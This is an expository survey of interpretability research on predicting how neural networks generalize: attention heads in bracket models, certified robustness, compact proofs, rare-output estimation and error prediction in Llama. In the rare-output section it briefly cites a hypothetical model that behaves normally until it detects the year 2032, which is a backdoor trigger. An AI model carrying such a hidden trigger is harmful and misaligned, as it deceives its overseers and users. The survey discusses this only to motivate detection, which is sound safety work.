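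The researchers grouped the models by their answers to the new strings and found three clusters. The first contained models that counted brackets, including 61 one-layer models and five three-layer models that scored exactly 0%. The second contained models that roughly followed the nesting rule, which two-layer models did most often. Only 28 models followed it closely enough to reach 90%, and three reached 100%. Scores varied most among three-layer models, and changing only the random seed could move a model's score by more than 90 percentage points.

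The third cluster, which was a surprise, contained 18 one-layer models, all trained without weight decay. They called a new string true if it started with an opening bracket. About 55% of the new strings start with a closing bracket, so these models scored about 55%. They can't have relied on this heuristic alone for familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets and so would score only about 75% on the ordinary test.

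Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic is left over from early in training. Many one-layer models that ended up counting had apparently gone through a phase of classifying new strings by the first bracket. Weight decay tends to remove parts of a network that are no longer needed to fit the training data, and no model trained with it kept the heuristic.

The behaviour also fits a single rule, which is to answer true when the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one. Every true string in the training data meets both conditions, and every false string fails the first. The training data is therefore consistent with at least three rules, although the researchers designed the task around two.

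### Attention that follows depth

To predict a model's rule, the researchers looked at the attention each head gives to the brackets when the model reaches the end of the string and produces its answer. A head tracks depth on a string if it gives every position with negative depth more attention than any other position, or gives every one of them less. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it tracked depth on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

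Nearly all of these heads were one of two types. A violation-detecting head attends more to positions with negative depth, which violate the nesting rule. A sign-matching head does the same if the string ends at a negative depth, but otherwise attends more to positions with zero or positive depth. The string `)(((` has depths −1, 0, 1 and 2, so a violation-detecting head attends more to the first bracket and a sign-matching head to the last three. In `()))`, with depths 1, 0, −1 and −2, both attend more to the last two. Among models with hierarchical heads on familiar strings, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both.

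The prediction was that a model with at least one hierarchical head on familiar strings would follow the nesting rule, meaning it would score above 50% on the new strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the rule (the prediction's precision), but only 68% of those that followed the rule had such a head (its recall). One-layer models had no hierarchical heads, and none learned the nesting rule.

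A model can lack these heads and still check nesting, because the task doesn't require selective attention. Suppose a first-layer head attends equally to all the brackets so far, counting each opening bracket as +1 and each closing one as −1. The average has the same sign as the depth, so the rest of the layer can mark each position with 1 if the depth is negative and 0 otherwise. A second-layer head that also attends equally to all positions then computes the share marked 1, which is zero only if no bracket closes too early.

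*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies this freedom in two-layer Transformers that predict the next bracket. A matched pair doesn't affect which brackets can come next, so its two brackets should cancel out in the model's computation. The paper proves, under some technical conditions, that a model needs this cancellation to predict optimally and that many attention patterns provide it, including uniform attention. The trained models did not usually develop the pattern people would expect, in which attention goes to the last unmatched opening bracket.

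### Attention compared with the training settings

Li and colleagues also compared the hierarchical heads with two other predictors. One was a classifier that used 15 general statistics of attention, such as the largest share a head gives to any position, with no information about depth. The other used only the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay. In the first test, the researchers fitted the predictors on 150 random models and tested them on the other 120. In the second, they held out all 30 models with a particular number of layers and weight decay. The table shows the AUC-ROC for identifying the models that followed the nesting rule:

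| Predictor | Random models held out | One combination held out |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For random models, the training settings predicted the rule better than attention did. The settings' score fell to 0.54 in the second test, which was almost inevitable because the 30 held-out models had the same number of layers and the same weight decay. The settings could rank these models only by the number of heads per layer, which had no significant effect on the rule. The second test therefore mainly shows that attention can help distinguish models that differ by chance. A developer with many similar models could first predict the rule from the settings, then use attention where the settings leave the rule uncertain.

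The general statistics predicted the rule slightly better than the hierarchical heads did, so predicting it did not require the concept of depth. But fitting a classifier on those statistics requires models whose rules are already known. A researcher can derive the prediction based on heads from the nesting rule, before testing any model on new strings.

### The same idea with English questions

The second experiment used 79 models trained to turn English statements into questions, a task from Qin and colleagues. The hierarchical rule moves the main auxiliary verb, while the linear rule moves the first one. The models had six layers and about 19 million weights, and differed essentially only in their random seeds. The researchers looked for an attention head in the first three layers that put more than a fifth of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar statements.

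They found such a head in 59 of the 79 models. As a predictor of the hierarchical rule, the head had a precision of 76% and a recall of 85%, which implies that 53 models followed the rule and that 45 of those had the head. Predicting each model's rule from whether it had the head was therefore right for 57 models (72%), only slightly better than the 67% from assuming that every model follows the hierarchical rule. With a somewhat different definition of following the rule, the head had an AUC-ROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for general attention statistics.

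The result may be modest because the sign is ambiguous. In familiar statements the first auxiliary is always the main one, so a head that only finds the first auxiliary would also meet the definition. The bracket heads are less ambiguous because a model can count brackets without working out where the depth is negative.

### Removing the attention pattern

The researchers used ablation to test whether the bracket models rely on their hierarchical heads. They replaced every head's attention with uniform attention, so that each position attended equally to all earlier ones. If hierarchical attention implements the nesting rule, a model should follow the rule less closely without it.

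This happened in models with violation-detecting heads on the new strings. In models with sign-matching heads there, ablation raised the nesting score, so these heads interfered with the nesting rule even though they were associated with it. Ablating one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions. Replacing each head's attention with its average pattern gave the same result.

The finding depends on which strings the researchers use to classify the heads. When they used familiar strings, as they did for the prediction, ablating heads of either type tended to lower the nesting score. A head can change type on new strings. These all end at depth zero, so a sign-matching head should focus on positions with zero or positive depth, but 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings became violation-detecting on new ones. Among all hierarchical heads, 23% no longer met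 the 80% criterion.

Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only about half a percentage point on average. Across models, its effects on familiar and new strings had a correlation of only 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. An ablation that changes nothing on familiar data is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

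Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, had found a related problem in Transformers that predict closing brackets. They simplified the inputs to one attention head by keeping only their main directions of variation, a common step in interpretability. With as few as four directions, the simplified model gave nearly the same answers as the original on familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original was almost always right, but the simplified model's answers differed considerably from the original's. A researcher who relied on the simplified model to explain the original would therefore have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

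In the question models, ablating the heads changed the average out-of-distribution score by less than one percentage point, so these heads neither clearly supported the hierarchical rule nor interfered with it. Li and colleagues therefore call the reversal in the bracket models "a proof of existence" and not a general result.

They suggest that a head that predicts a rule but interferes with it may be a side effect of learning the rule, or may malfunction on new data. The first explanation is plausible because a head can separate positions by depth only if an earlier layer has computed something about the depth at each position. The nesting rule needs that information, while the counting rule needs only the final depth. A model that computes depth for the nesting rule might also develop a head that responds to depth without helping to apply the rule. Sign-matching heads are probably not leftovers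 from early training like the first-bracket heuristic, because they were more common in models trained with weight decay.

### Whether a useful sign has to be a cause

Li and colleagues argue that a pattern can help predict a model's behaviour even if the pattern plays no part in causing that behaviour. They compare their method to twin studies, which reveal the influence of genes by comparing identical and fraternal pairs. By contrast, editing a single gene can be less informative if it disrupts unrelated processes. This is a form of instrumentalism, the view that science should aim for accurate predictions and need not establish that the things in its theories are real.

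Chou and colleagues make a similar argument for their geometric measures of image networks. Physicians knew cholesterol was linked to heart disease risk well before anyone had mapped the biological pathways. Researchers could likewise use a marker to predict network failures before they understand the mechanism.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defends the opposite emphasis. It distinguishes three kinds of claim. Associational claims are about which things occur together, interventional claims are about what happens when someone changes one of them, and counterfactual claims are about what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence for one kind does not establish the next. If a head and a rule occur together, the head may cause the rule, or something else may cause both.

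The head prediction is only an associational claim, so it doesn't overstate its evidence in this way. Joshi and colleagues' second objection is more serious. They argue that success on one set of cases supports a conclusion about others only if it rules out explanations that work for the first set but fail elsewhere. If a developer took a model pretrained on computer code that already had depth-tracking heads and fine-tuned it on the bracket strings, the model might learn to count but keep those heads, making the prediction wrong. The held-out tests can't exclude this, because all 270 models have the same basic architecture and learned only from bracket strings.

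Causal evidence is more informative if the intervention has the same effect on several kinds of data. A researcher who tested uniform attention only on familiar strings would have found almost no effect and might have concluded that the attention patterns didn't matter. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that features with a causal role were the most robust predictors of correct answers from language models.

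Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, tested an internal sign on more varied models. For each class of image, they identified a circuit, the small part of a network that produces the answer for that class. They then measured how similar the circuits were across domains, on a scale from 0 to 1. With S_ij as the similarity between the circuit for class i in one domain and the circuit for class j in another, their score for c classes is

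CAS = (1/c) Σ_i S_ii − (1/(c(c−1))) Σ_{i≠j} S_ij

Suppose two classes have within-class similarities of 0.8 and 0.7, and the similarities between them are 0.3 and 0.2. The score is the difference between the two averages, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. It is high when a network processes each class the same way across domains and keeps the classes separate.

The researchers tested the score on 48 models, which combined four architectures, four training methods and three kinds of regularization. On the PACS images, its rank correlation with out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for a common measure of similarity between activations. They also proved that, with enough sampled domains, the estimated scores put the models in the same order as their true scores. They assumed that this order matches the models' accuracy and checked that only by experiment. The architectures ranged from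 a simple network to a large Transformer, so some of the models may have been easy to rank.

### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

In the position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (May 2026) argue that interpretability could become a way to evaluate models if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a test could prove it wrong, reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism again in repeated runs and after small changes to the inputs, and predictive if it states in advance what a model will do under specified conditions.

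Their main example is a neuron that makes a translation model choose the masculine form in Spanish. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". Both interpretations fit every sentence like those in the training data, and only sentences about women who are doctors or men who aren't can show which is right. So an interpretation can be underspecified in the same way as a network, as with the head that might find either the main auxiliary or the first one.

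Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against these standards and find that none meets every standard and that attention analysis fails all three. The bracket study does better than this rating suggests, because it makes an exact prediction that tests on new strings could disprove, and the researchers released the models so that others can repeat the analysis. It is weakest on reproducibility, since many heads behave differently on new strings.

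### What the prediction requires

The researchers looked for attention to depth because they already knew nesting was a possible rule. They discovered the first-bracket heuristic only from the models' answers to new strings, not from the heads. For most practical tasks, nobody has a complete list of the rules a model might have learned, or a test set that separates them.

To measure how reliable a sign is, researchers also need many models whose behaviour is known. Training the bracket models took about 25 hours on a modern GPU, but training hundreds of copies of a large language model would be far too expensive. Li and colleagues add that individual attention heads may matter less in larger models.

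In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript. These agents had to predict how one model responds to particular edits, whereas the task in the bracket study was to predict which of two known rules a model follows.

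## Proved bounds on what a network will do

Attention heads helped predict which rule the bracket models would follow, but nothing guaranteed that the prediction would hold on a new kind of string. A proof can give such a guarantee for the inputs it covers. If someone proves that a network is right on every input in a set S, its accuracy on inputs from S stays at 100% however their frequencies change. Errors can then come only from inputs outside S or from a change in which answers are correct.

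A bound on average accuracy protects less. Suppose a shift makes no input more than k times as likely as before and leaves the correct answers alone. Then

P_new(error) ≤ k · P_old(error)

If the old error rate is at most 0.1%, the new error rate is at most 1% when k is 10. When k is 1,000, the bound is 100%, which rules nothing out. To remain useful under a large shift, a guarantee has to cover every input separately or start from a very small probability of error.

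### Certifying a radius around an image

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for every image close to a given one. Its original purpose was to defend classifiers against adversarial perturbations, small changes that an attacker chooses to cause a wrong answer. The method turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of x, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer.

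Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the image can change before the majority answer might change. Let p be a lower bound on the probability that f gives a noisy copy the majority class. Then g gives the same answer for every image within a distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

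The proof works by finding the worst classifier that is consistent with p. For a given change δ, this is one whose decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ. Adding δ to the image moves it ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations towards the boundary, so the share of noisy copies that keep the original answer falls from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a change of length 0.5 lowers the share from 90% to 61%, and a change of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%. Any other classifier with the same p keeps at least as large a share under changes of the same length. No method could certify a larger radius from σ and p alone, because f might be the worst-case classifier.

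The theorem assumes nothing about how f works, so it applies to networks of any size. But nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so developers estimate it from samples, and the certificate holds only with high probability. If all 1,000 noisy copies of an input get the same answer, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 2.5σ. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to about 3.8σ.

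Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that g classifies correctly and for which the certified radius is at least that large. Cohen and colleagues reported these results for ImageNet:

| Radius | σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but also hides details that the classifier needs, so ordinary accuracy falls.

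Reported figures are much higher for newer methods on small images. On CIFAR-10, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 86.1% at radius 0.5 and 81.0% at radius 3, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. These radii measure the sum of the absolute changes in pixel values. That sum is never smaller than the ordinary distance used for the ImageNet results, so a radius of 3 covers fewer changes here. The method also replaces the network near each image with a linear approximation, so its result is only an estimate unless the error of that approximation also has a proven limit.

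### Why a radius says little about a new hospital

A radius of 1 covers a change in a single pixel value from black to white, or in 1,000 values by 8 levels out of 255. Natural shifts usually change nearly all the values. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so brightening the whole image by b changes it by a distance of b√150,528, or about 388b. A radius of 1 therefore covers a brightening of only about two thirds of a level, and a radius of 3 covers about two levels. A different X-ray machine could easily change the image more than that, and images from another country show different people and places.

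A developer can still compute a certificate around each image from the new hospital. It would show that the answer is stable under small changes to the image, but not that it is correct. A pneumonia detector that relies on the metal token in the corner of the frame could give a wrong answer with a large certified radius, because small changes leave the token visible.

Researchers can also certify a network's predictions for changes other than small pixel perturbations. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists extensions of smoothing to rotations, translations and more general changes in an image's content. These extensions help when a developer can write the expected shift as a formula, such as a rotation of up to ten degrees, but nobody has such a formula for the difference between two hospitals' images.

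### Proving accuracy from a network's mechanism

Smoothing treats the network as a black box. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead used knowledge of a network's mechanism to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained 151 one-layer Transformers, each with one attention head and a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

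The models all work in much the same way. The head gives larger numbers more attention, with each increase of 1 multiplying a number's attention by about 3.4, and copies the number with the most attention to the output. The order of the numbers has little effect, and neither does the direct path, which carries information about the last number without passing through the head.

Each proof consists of a program that computes a lower bound on a model's accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument that the bound is valid for any model with this architecture. Running the program on a particular model completes the proof for that model. The record of that run makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so the researchers measured length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

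The simplest program tries every sequence. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, and each extra number in the sequence multiplies the number of sequences by 64. A second program uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. For the sequence 3, 7, 50, 20, it checks sequences made up only of 50, 20 and at most one of the other two numbers. If the model is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original. This method, called the cubic proof, covers about 64³ combinations of numbers instead of 64⁴. With some reuse of intermediate results, that reduces the work to about 2²⁵ operations.

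Even shorter proofs use the researchers' finding that the model gives small numbers very little attention. A program can therefore treat all sufficiently small numbers as one group and assume that the model received the most harmful of them.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without regrouping | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

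The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the exhaustive one, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. The next reduction shortens the proof by only a factor of 16 and weakens the bound by another 25 points.

Regrouping, which the last row leaves out, can use knowledge of the mechanism to tighten a bound without lengthening the proof. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms that both depend on a number y. When y is 1, the terms are 0 and −10, and when y is 2, they are −10 and 0, so the sum is always −10. A program that minimizes each term separately gets a lower bound of −20, because it combines values that never occur together. If the researcher knows that the second term depends mainly on y, the program can move that term's average for each y into the first term before minimizing, which gives a bound of −10.

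Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. To measure how much understanding each one used, they counted the values someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour completely. This number was about a billion for the exhaustive proof, 16,000 for the cubic proof and 4,000 to 8,000 for the shorter ones. Shorter proofs generally left fewer values unexplained. The researchers could not shorten the part of the proof that covers copying, which was also the part of the mechanism they understood least well.

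These bounds assume that all sequences are equally likely, so they may no longer hold if some become more common than others. For example, the copying step is less reliable for numbers below about 7. All four numbers are that small in only 0.014% of sequences, so these cases barely affect average accuracy. If the model later received only such sequences, even the exact average accuracy of 99.92% would guarantee nothing about its accuracy on them. The cubic proof also identifies individual sequences on which the model must be right, however often they occur.

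### How small unexplained parts loosen the bound

A proof must cover the worst case for anything it leaves unexplained. The program therefore gives the unexplained part whatever value would most reduce the network's performance, rather than the zero or average used in ordinary ablation.

Suppose 100 unexplained parts can each change a score by at most 0.1. If their effects are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, they typically add up to 1 or less. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and add up to 10. If the correct answer leads by 5, the model will almost always be right, but a proof that uses only the maximum effect of each part has to count it as wrong.

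In the study, the models' attention scores form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. One pattern, in which the score rises with the column's number and is the same in every row, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so replacing the table with this pattern causes only a small error. But computing the table takes time because it is a product of several matrices. When the researchers instead simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound became orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the proved accuracy was trivial.

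The direct path caused a similar problem. It contributes almost nothing to the models' answers, but a standard bound on what a simplified version leaves out reduced the proved accuracy to about 0.0003%. With a more careful bound, a proof of about the same length gave 63%.

The amount left unexplained also varied between models. Even with the same type of proof, the proved accuracy was usually higher when the main attention pattern was more dominant. A proof can therefore help check an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess any explanation of a mechanism, since an accurate explanation should give a tight bound and a simple one should give a short proof.

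Gross and colleagues also tested 604 models on sequences of other lengths, but all had one layer and lacked the multilayer perceptrons (blocks of neurons without attention) found in ordinary Transformers. Unexplained errors can grow with each added layer. The researchers doubt that a short explanation always exists for why random errors don't add up in a real network. They suggest that future work could replace worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behavior.

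### Estimating the probability of a rare output

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, is trying to develop such estimates, especially for failures so rare that random testing would miss them. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If a failure has a one-in-a-billion probability on a broad range of inputs, and a shift makes no input more than a million times as likely, the failure rate after the shift is at most one in a thousand. The difficulty is measuring the probability before the shift.

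*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares four methods for estimating how often a Transformer will choose a particular token, or piece of text, as its next output. Wu and Hilton tested them on models with one, two and four layers, separately for each of eight sources of random token strings, such as English words and Python code. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities and selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

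Two of the methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that produce the target token, sample them more often than they naturally occur, and correct for this afterwards. With p(x) as the natural probability of an input and q(x) as its probability in the search,

P(target) = average over samples from q of [p(x)/q(x)] · 1[target]

The last factor is 1 if the model outputs the target and 0 otherwise. If the target appears in 1% of samples, and the search made those inputs 100,000 times as common, the estimate is one in ten million. One version, ITGIS, chooses each input token independently, and the other, MHIS, changes one token at a time based on the rest of the string.

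The other two methods use the model's internal activations or its output scores and need no input that triggers the target. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) takes three steps:

1. Record the final activations for n random inputs.
2. Split each activation into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing the rest.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, and count how many of the n² combinations would produce the target.

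Suppose the target requires an unusual value in both parts, each with a probability of one in 10,000. Among 65,000 inputs, six or seven will have each unusual value, but probably none will have both. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion combinations, about 43 of which have both values. This gives the correct estimate of one in 100 million if the parts are independent. A simpler method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

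Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p̂ of a true probability p by

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The table shows the average loss. The first row gives the same estimate for every token. It represents ordinary sampling, because 65,000 random inputs would almost never produce any of these tokens.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
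|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and QLD's lead over a constant estimate fell from 0.80 to 0.46 as the models grew from one layer to four. More samples improved QLD only up to a point, because the two parts it treats as independent are not really independent. Wu and Hilton still see more promise in methods like QLD, because importance sampling depends on finding an input that triggers the failure, and sometimes that is practically impossible. For example, there is no practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output of the cryptographic function SHA-256, but treating the function as random gives an estimate of that output's probability.

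The ranking also depends on how researchers score the methods. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often gives, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In practice those would be unknown. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used a loss that needs no such adjustment:

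loss = ∫ (s − p)(s + c)^(−α) ds, from s = p to s = p̂

The small constant c keeps the loss finite when p̂ is zero. A larger α penalizes underestimates more heavily. With α = 2 and c = 0, this is the loss Wu and Hilton used.

Parulekar and Liu also introduced an estimator, GA-AMLS, which samples activations from a distribution fitted to the model's real activations. It repeatedly discards the samples furthest from producing the target, copies the rest and makes small random changes to the copies. If half survive each round and it takes 20 rounds to reach the target, the estimated probability is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. When under- and overestimates were penalized about equally (α = 1.5), GA-AMLS beat all the earlier methods on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, QLD did better because it tends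 to overestimate. Some of GA-AMLS's worst underestimates came from a poor match between the fitted distribution and the real activations.

Both studies used the same small models, with input strings much simpler than real text. They also counted only single output tokens, whereas a harmful plan or a piece of sabotaged code involves many.

### Estimates without running the network

In the longer term, ARC aims to calculate a network's average behaviour from its structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the possible gain with a catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions are met, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs. Someone who knew the structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

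In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved part of this aim for multilayer perceptrons with random, untrained weights. Their method, cumulant propagation, tracks a description of the whole input distribution through the network. For example, a single ReLU neuron might receive two independent standard normal inputs with weights 0.6 and 0.8. Their weighted sum is also standard normal, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the neuron's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average over 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006.

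In deeper networks the activations are no longer normally distributed, so the method tracks their means, covariances and higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. The researchers proved that, for polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of layers, the best version needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, provided the required error is small enough. The proof concerns the average error over random networks, so it gives no guarantee for a particular one.

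In experiments on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for those with four. For networks with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. In a test on rare outputs in four-layer networks, the method used about as many operations as sampling 5,695 inputs, and its relative error was below 30% even for probabilities 100 times smaller than one in 5,695. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

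Depth remains an obstacle. The researchers conjecture that when the method tracks cumulants up to order K in a network with L hidden layers of width n, its error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K. In June 2026, a contest to improve on ARC's algorithms increased the depth of its networks from 8 layers to 32 at the same width (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). For K = 3, this raises the conjectured error bound 64-fold. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a post on the contest's forum, methods of this type were no longer competitive at that depth.

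Training is a larger obstacle, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains. The method keeps the low-order cumulants because they matter most in a random network, but training can make some high-order ones important. ARC hopes to record such structure as it develops during training and pass it to the estimator. In a 2026 overview, a researcher at ARC wrote that the group did not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this. The estimator would also need a description of the inputs people send to a model, whereas the experiments used random numbers from a known distribution.

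## Predicting which answers of a language model will be wrong

A proved bound or an estimated failure rate describes a network's behaviour over many inputs. Someone who relies on a language model also needs to know which individual answers to distrust, usually without the right answers to compare them with. Huang and colleagues tested whether knowing part of a model's internal mechanism helps to find wrong answers after the prompts change. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights.

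Researchers collected prompts with known right answers and used them to build several error predictors. They then changed the prompts without changing how to solve the task, for example by adding typos, and measured how well each predictor separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Out-of-distribution here means different from the original prompts rather than from the model's training data, which researchers often can't access.

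### Confidence and ordinary probes

The simplest predictor is the model's confidence. A language model writes one token at a time and gives each token a probability c_i. The confidence of an answer with n tokens is the average logarithm

(1/n) Σ log c_i

The average log-probability of an answer's tokens can help predict whether the answer is wrong. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, this average corresponds to a probability of 0.6 per token. The method works best when the answer has a fixed form, such as a letter. In free text, the model can express the same answer in many ways, so a low probability may reflect only uncertainty about the wording.

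Another predictor is a probe trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations. Researchers often take the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. The probe can use any feature that correlates with errors in its training prompts, including those unrelated to how the model solves the task.

### Locating a causal variable

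Huang and colleagues looked instead for activations that play a known part in the solution. One of their tasks asks questions such as "Does the following item cost between $5 and $10? Item: $7." An algorithm for it needs two checks:

L = (price is above the lower bound)
U = (price is below the upper bound)
Answer "yes" if L and U are both true, and otherwise "no".

Earlier research found that language models solve the task roughly this way. To find where a model stores L, researchers use interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. They run the model on two prompts, called the base and the source, and copy part of the source's activations into the base run. Suppose the base is the question above, where both checks are true, and the source is the question of whether a $9 item costs between $12 and $18, where L is false and U is true. The model's answer to the base question should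 change from "yes" to "no" if the copied activations contain only L, and stay the same if they contain only U.

A variable rarely corresponds to a single neuron, so the researchers have to find the right directions in activation space. Distributed alignment search does this by training. Let r_base and r_source be the activations at the same location in the two runs, and let R be a matrix whose rows are perpendicular directions of length 1. The intervention replaces the base activations with

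r_new = r_base + RᵀR (r_source − r_base)

This copies the source's values along the chosen directions and leaves everything else unchanged. For example, take a location with two activations and one chosen direction, (0.6, 0.8). If r_base is (5, 0) and r_source is (0, 10), their values along that direction are 3 and 8. The new activations are (5, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (8, 4). Their value along the chosen direction is 8, the same as the source's, and their value along the perpendicular direction is the same as the base's.

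The search has four steps:

1. Choose a location, meaning a layer and a token.
2. Take many pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly, and use the algorithm to work out what the answer to each base prompt should be after the swap.
3. Adjust R to raise the probability that the model gives to those answers.
4. Measure the share of swaps that produce the expected answer, called the interchange intervention accuracy, and compare locations.

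Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs for each search. In the price task, they found both checks at the whole-number part of the item's price. The best layers were around 8 to 10 for the lower-bound check (L) and 11 to 12 for the upper-bound check (U). The model may sometimes skip the upper-bound check when the lower-bound check has already failed.

### Transplanting the variable from a new prompt

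Counterfactual simulation uses these locations to judge an answer to a new prompt. It assumes that a model which is consistently right has a systematic way of solving the task, and that an answer produced in some other way is more likely to be wrong. The method takes the variable V from the run on the new prompt x, inserts it into k known prompts in turn, and counts how often the output changes as the algorithm says it should:

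score(x) = (1/k) Σ_i 1[answer to known prompt i with V from x = answer the algorithm implies]

Suppose the model answers "yes" when asked whether an item at 12 lira costs between 10 and 15 lira. If it followed the algorithm, both L (the price is high enough) and U (the price is low enough) are true. To test L, the researcher takes 20 known dollar prompts to which the model answered "no" because the item was too cheap, and inserts the value of L from the lira prompt into each. The answer should change to "yes". If it does in 17 cases, the score for L is 0.85. The researcher then tests U in the same way. Using many known prompts averages out the influence of their other details.

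To work out the implied answer, the researcher needs to know what value V should have on the new prompt. In the paper, this value can come from either the prompt or the model's answer. For the price task, anyone who can calculate the checks from the prompt already knows the right answer and doesn't need an error predictor. In a real application, the value would usually have to come from the model's answer. The score then measures whether the activations support that answer, so it could miss an error in which the model computed the wrong value but encoded it clearly.

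Value probing takes less computation and requires no transplants. The researchers train a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the directions they have found, using only known prompts that the model answered correctly. They then use the classifier's highest probability on a new prompt to predict whether the model's answer is right. If the classifier gives "L is true" a probability of 0.97, the answer is probably right. If it gives 0.55, the activations lie near the boundary between true and false, and the answer is more doubtful. Unlike a correctness probe, this classifier needs no examples of wrong answers, which can be hard to collect when a model rarely makes mistakes.

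Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign lowered the model's accuracy on the price task from 96% to 91%. On the lira prompts, the AUC-ROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.856 for counterfactual simulation, 0.631 for confidence, and 0.627 for the probe on the last prompt token. The probe had been the best method on the dollar prompts, with an AUC-ROC of 0.955 compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation.

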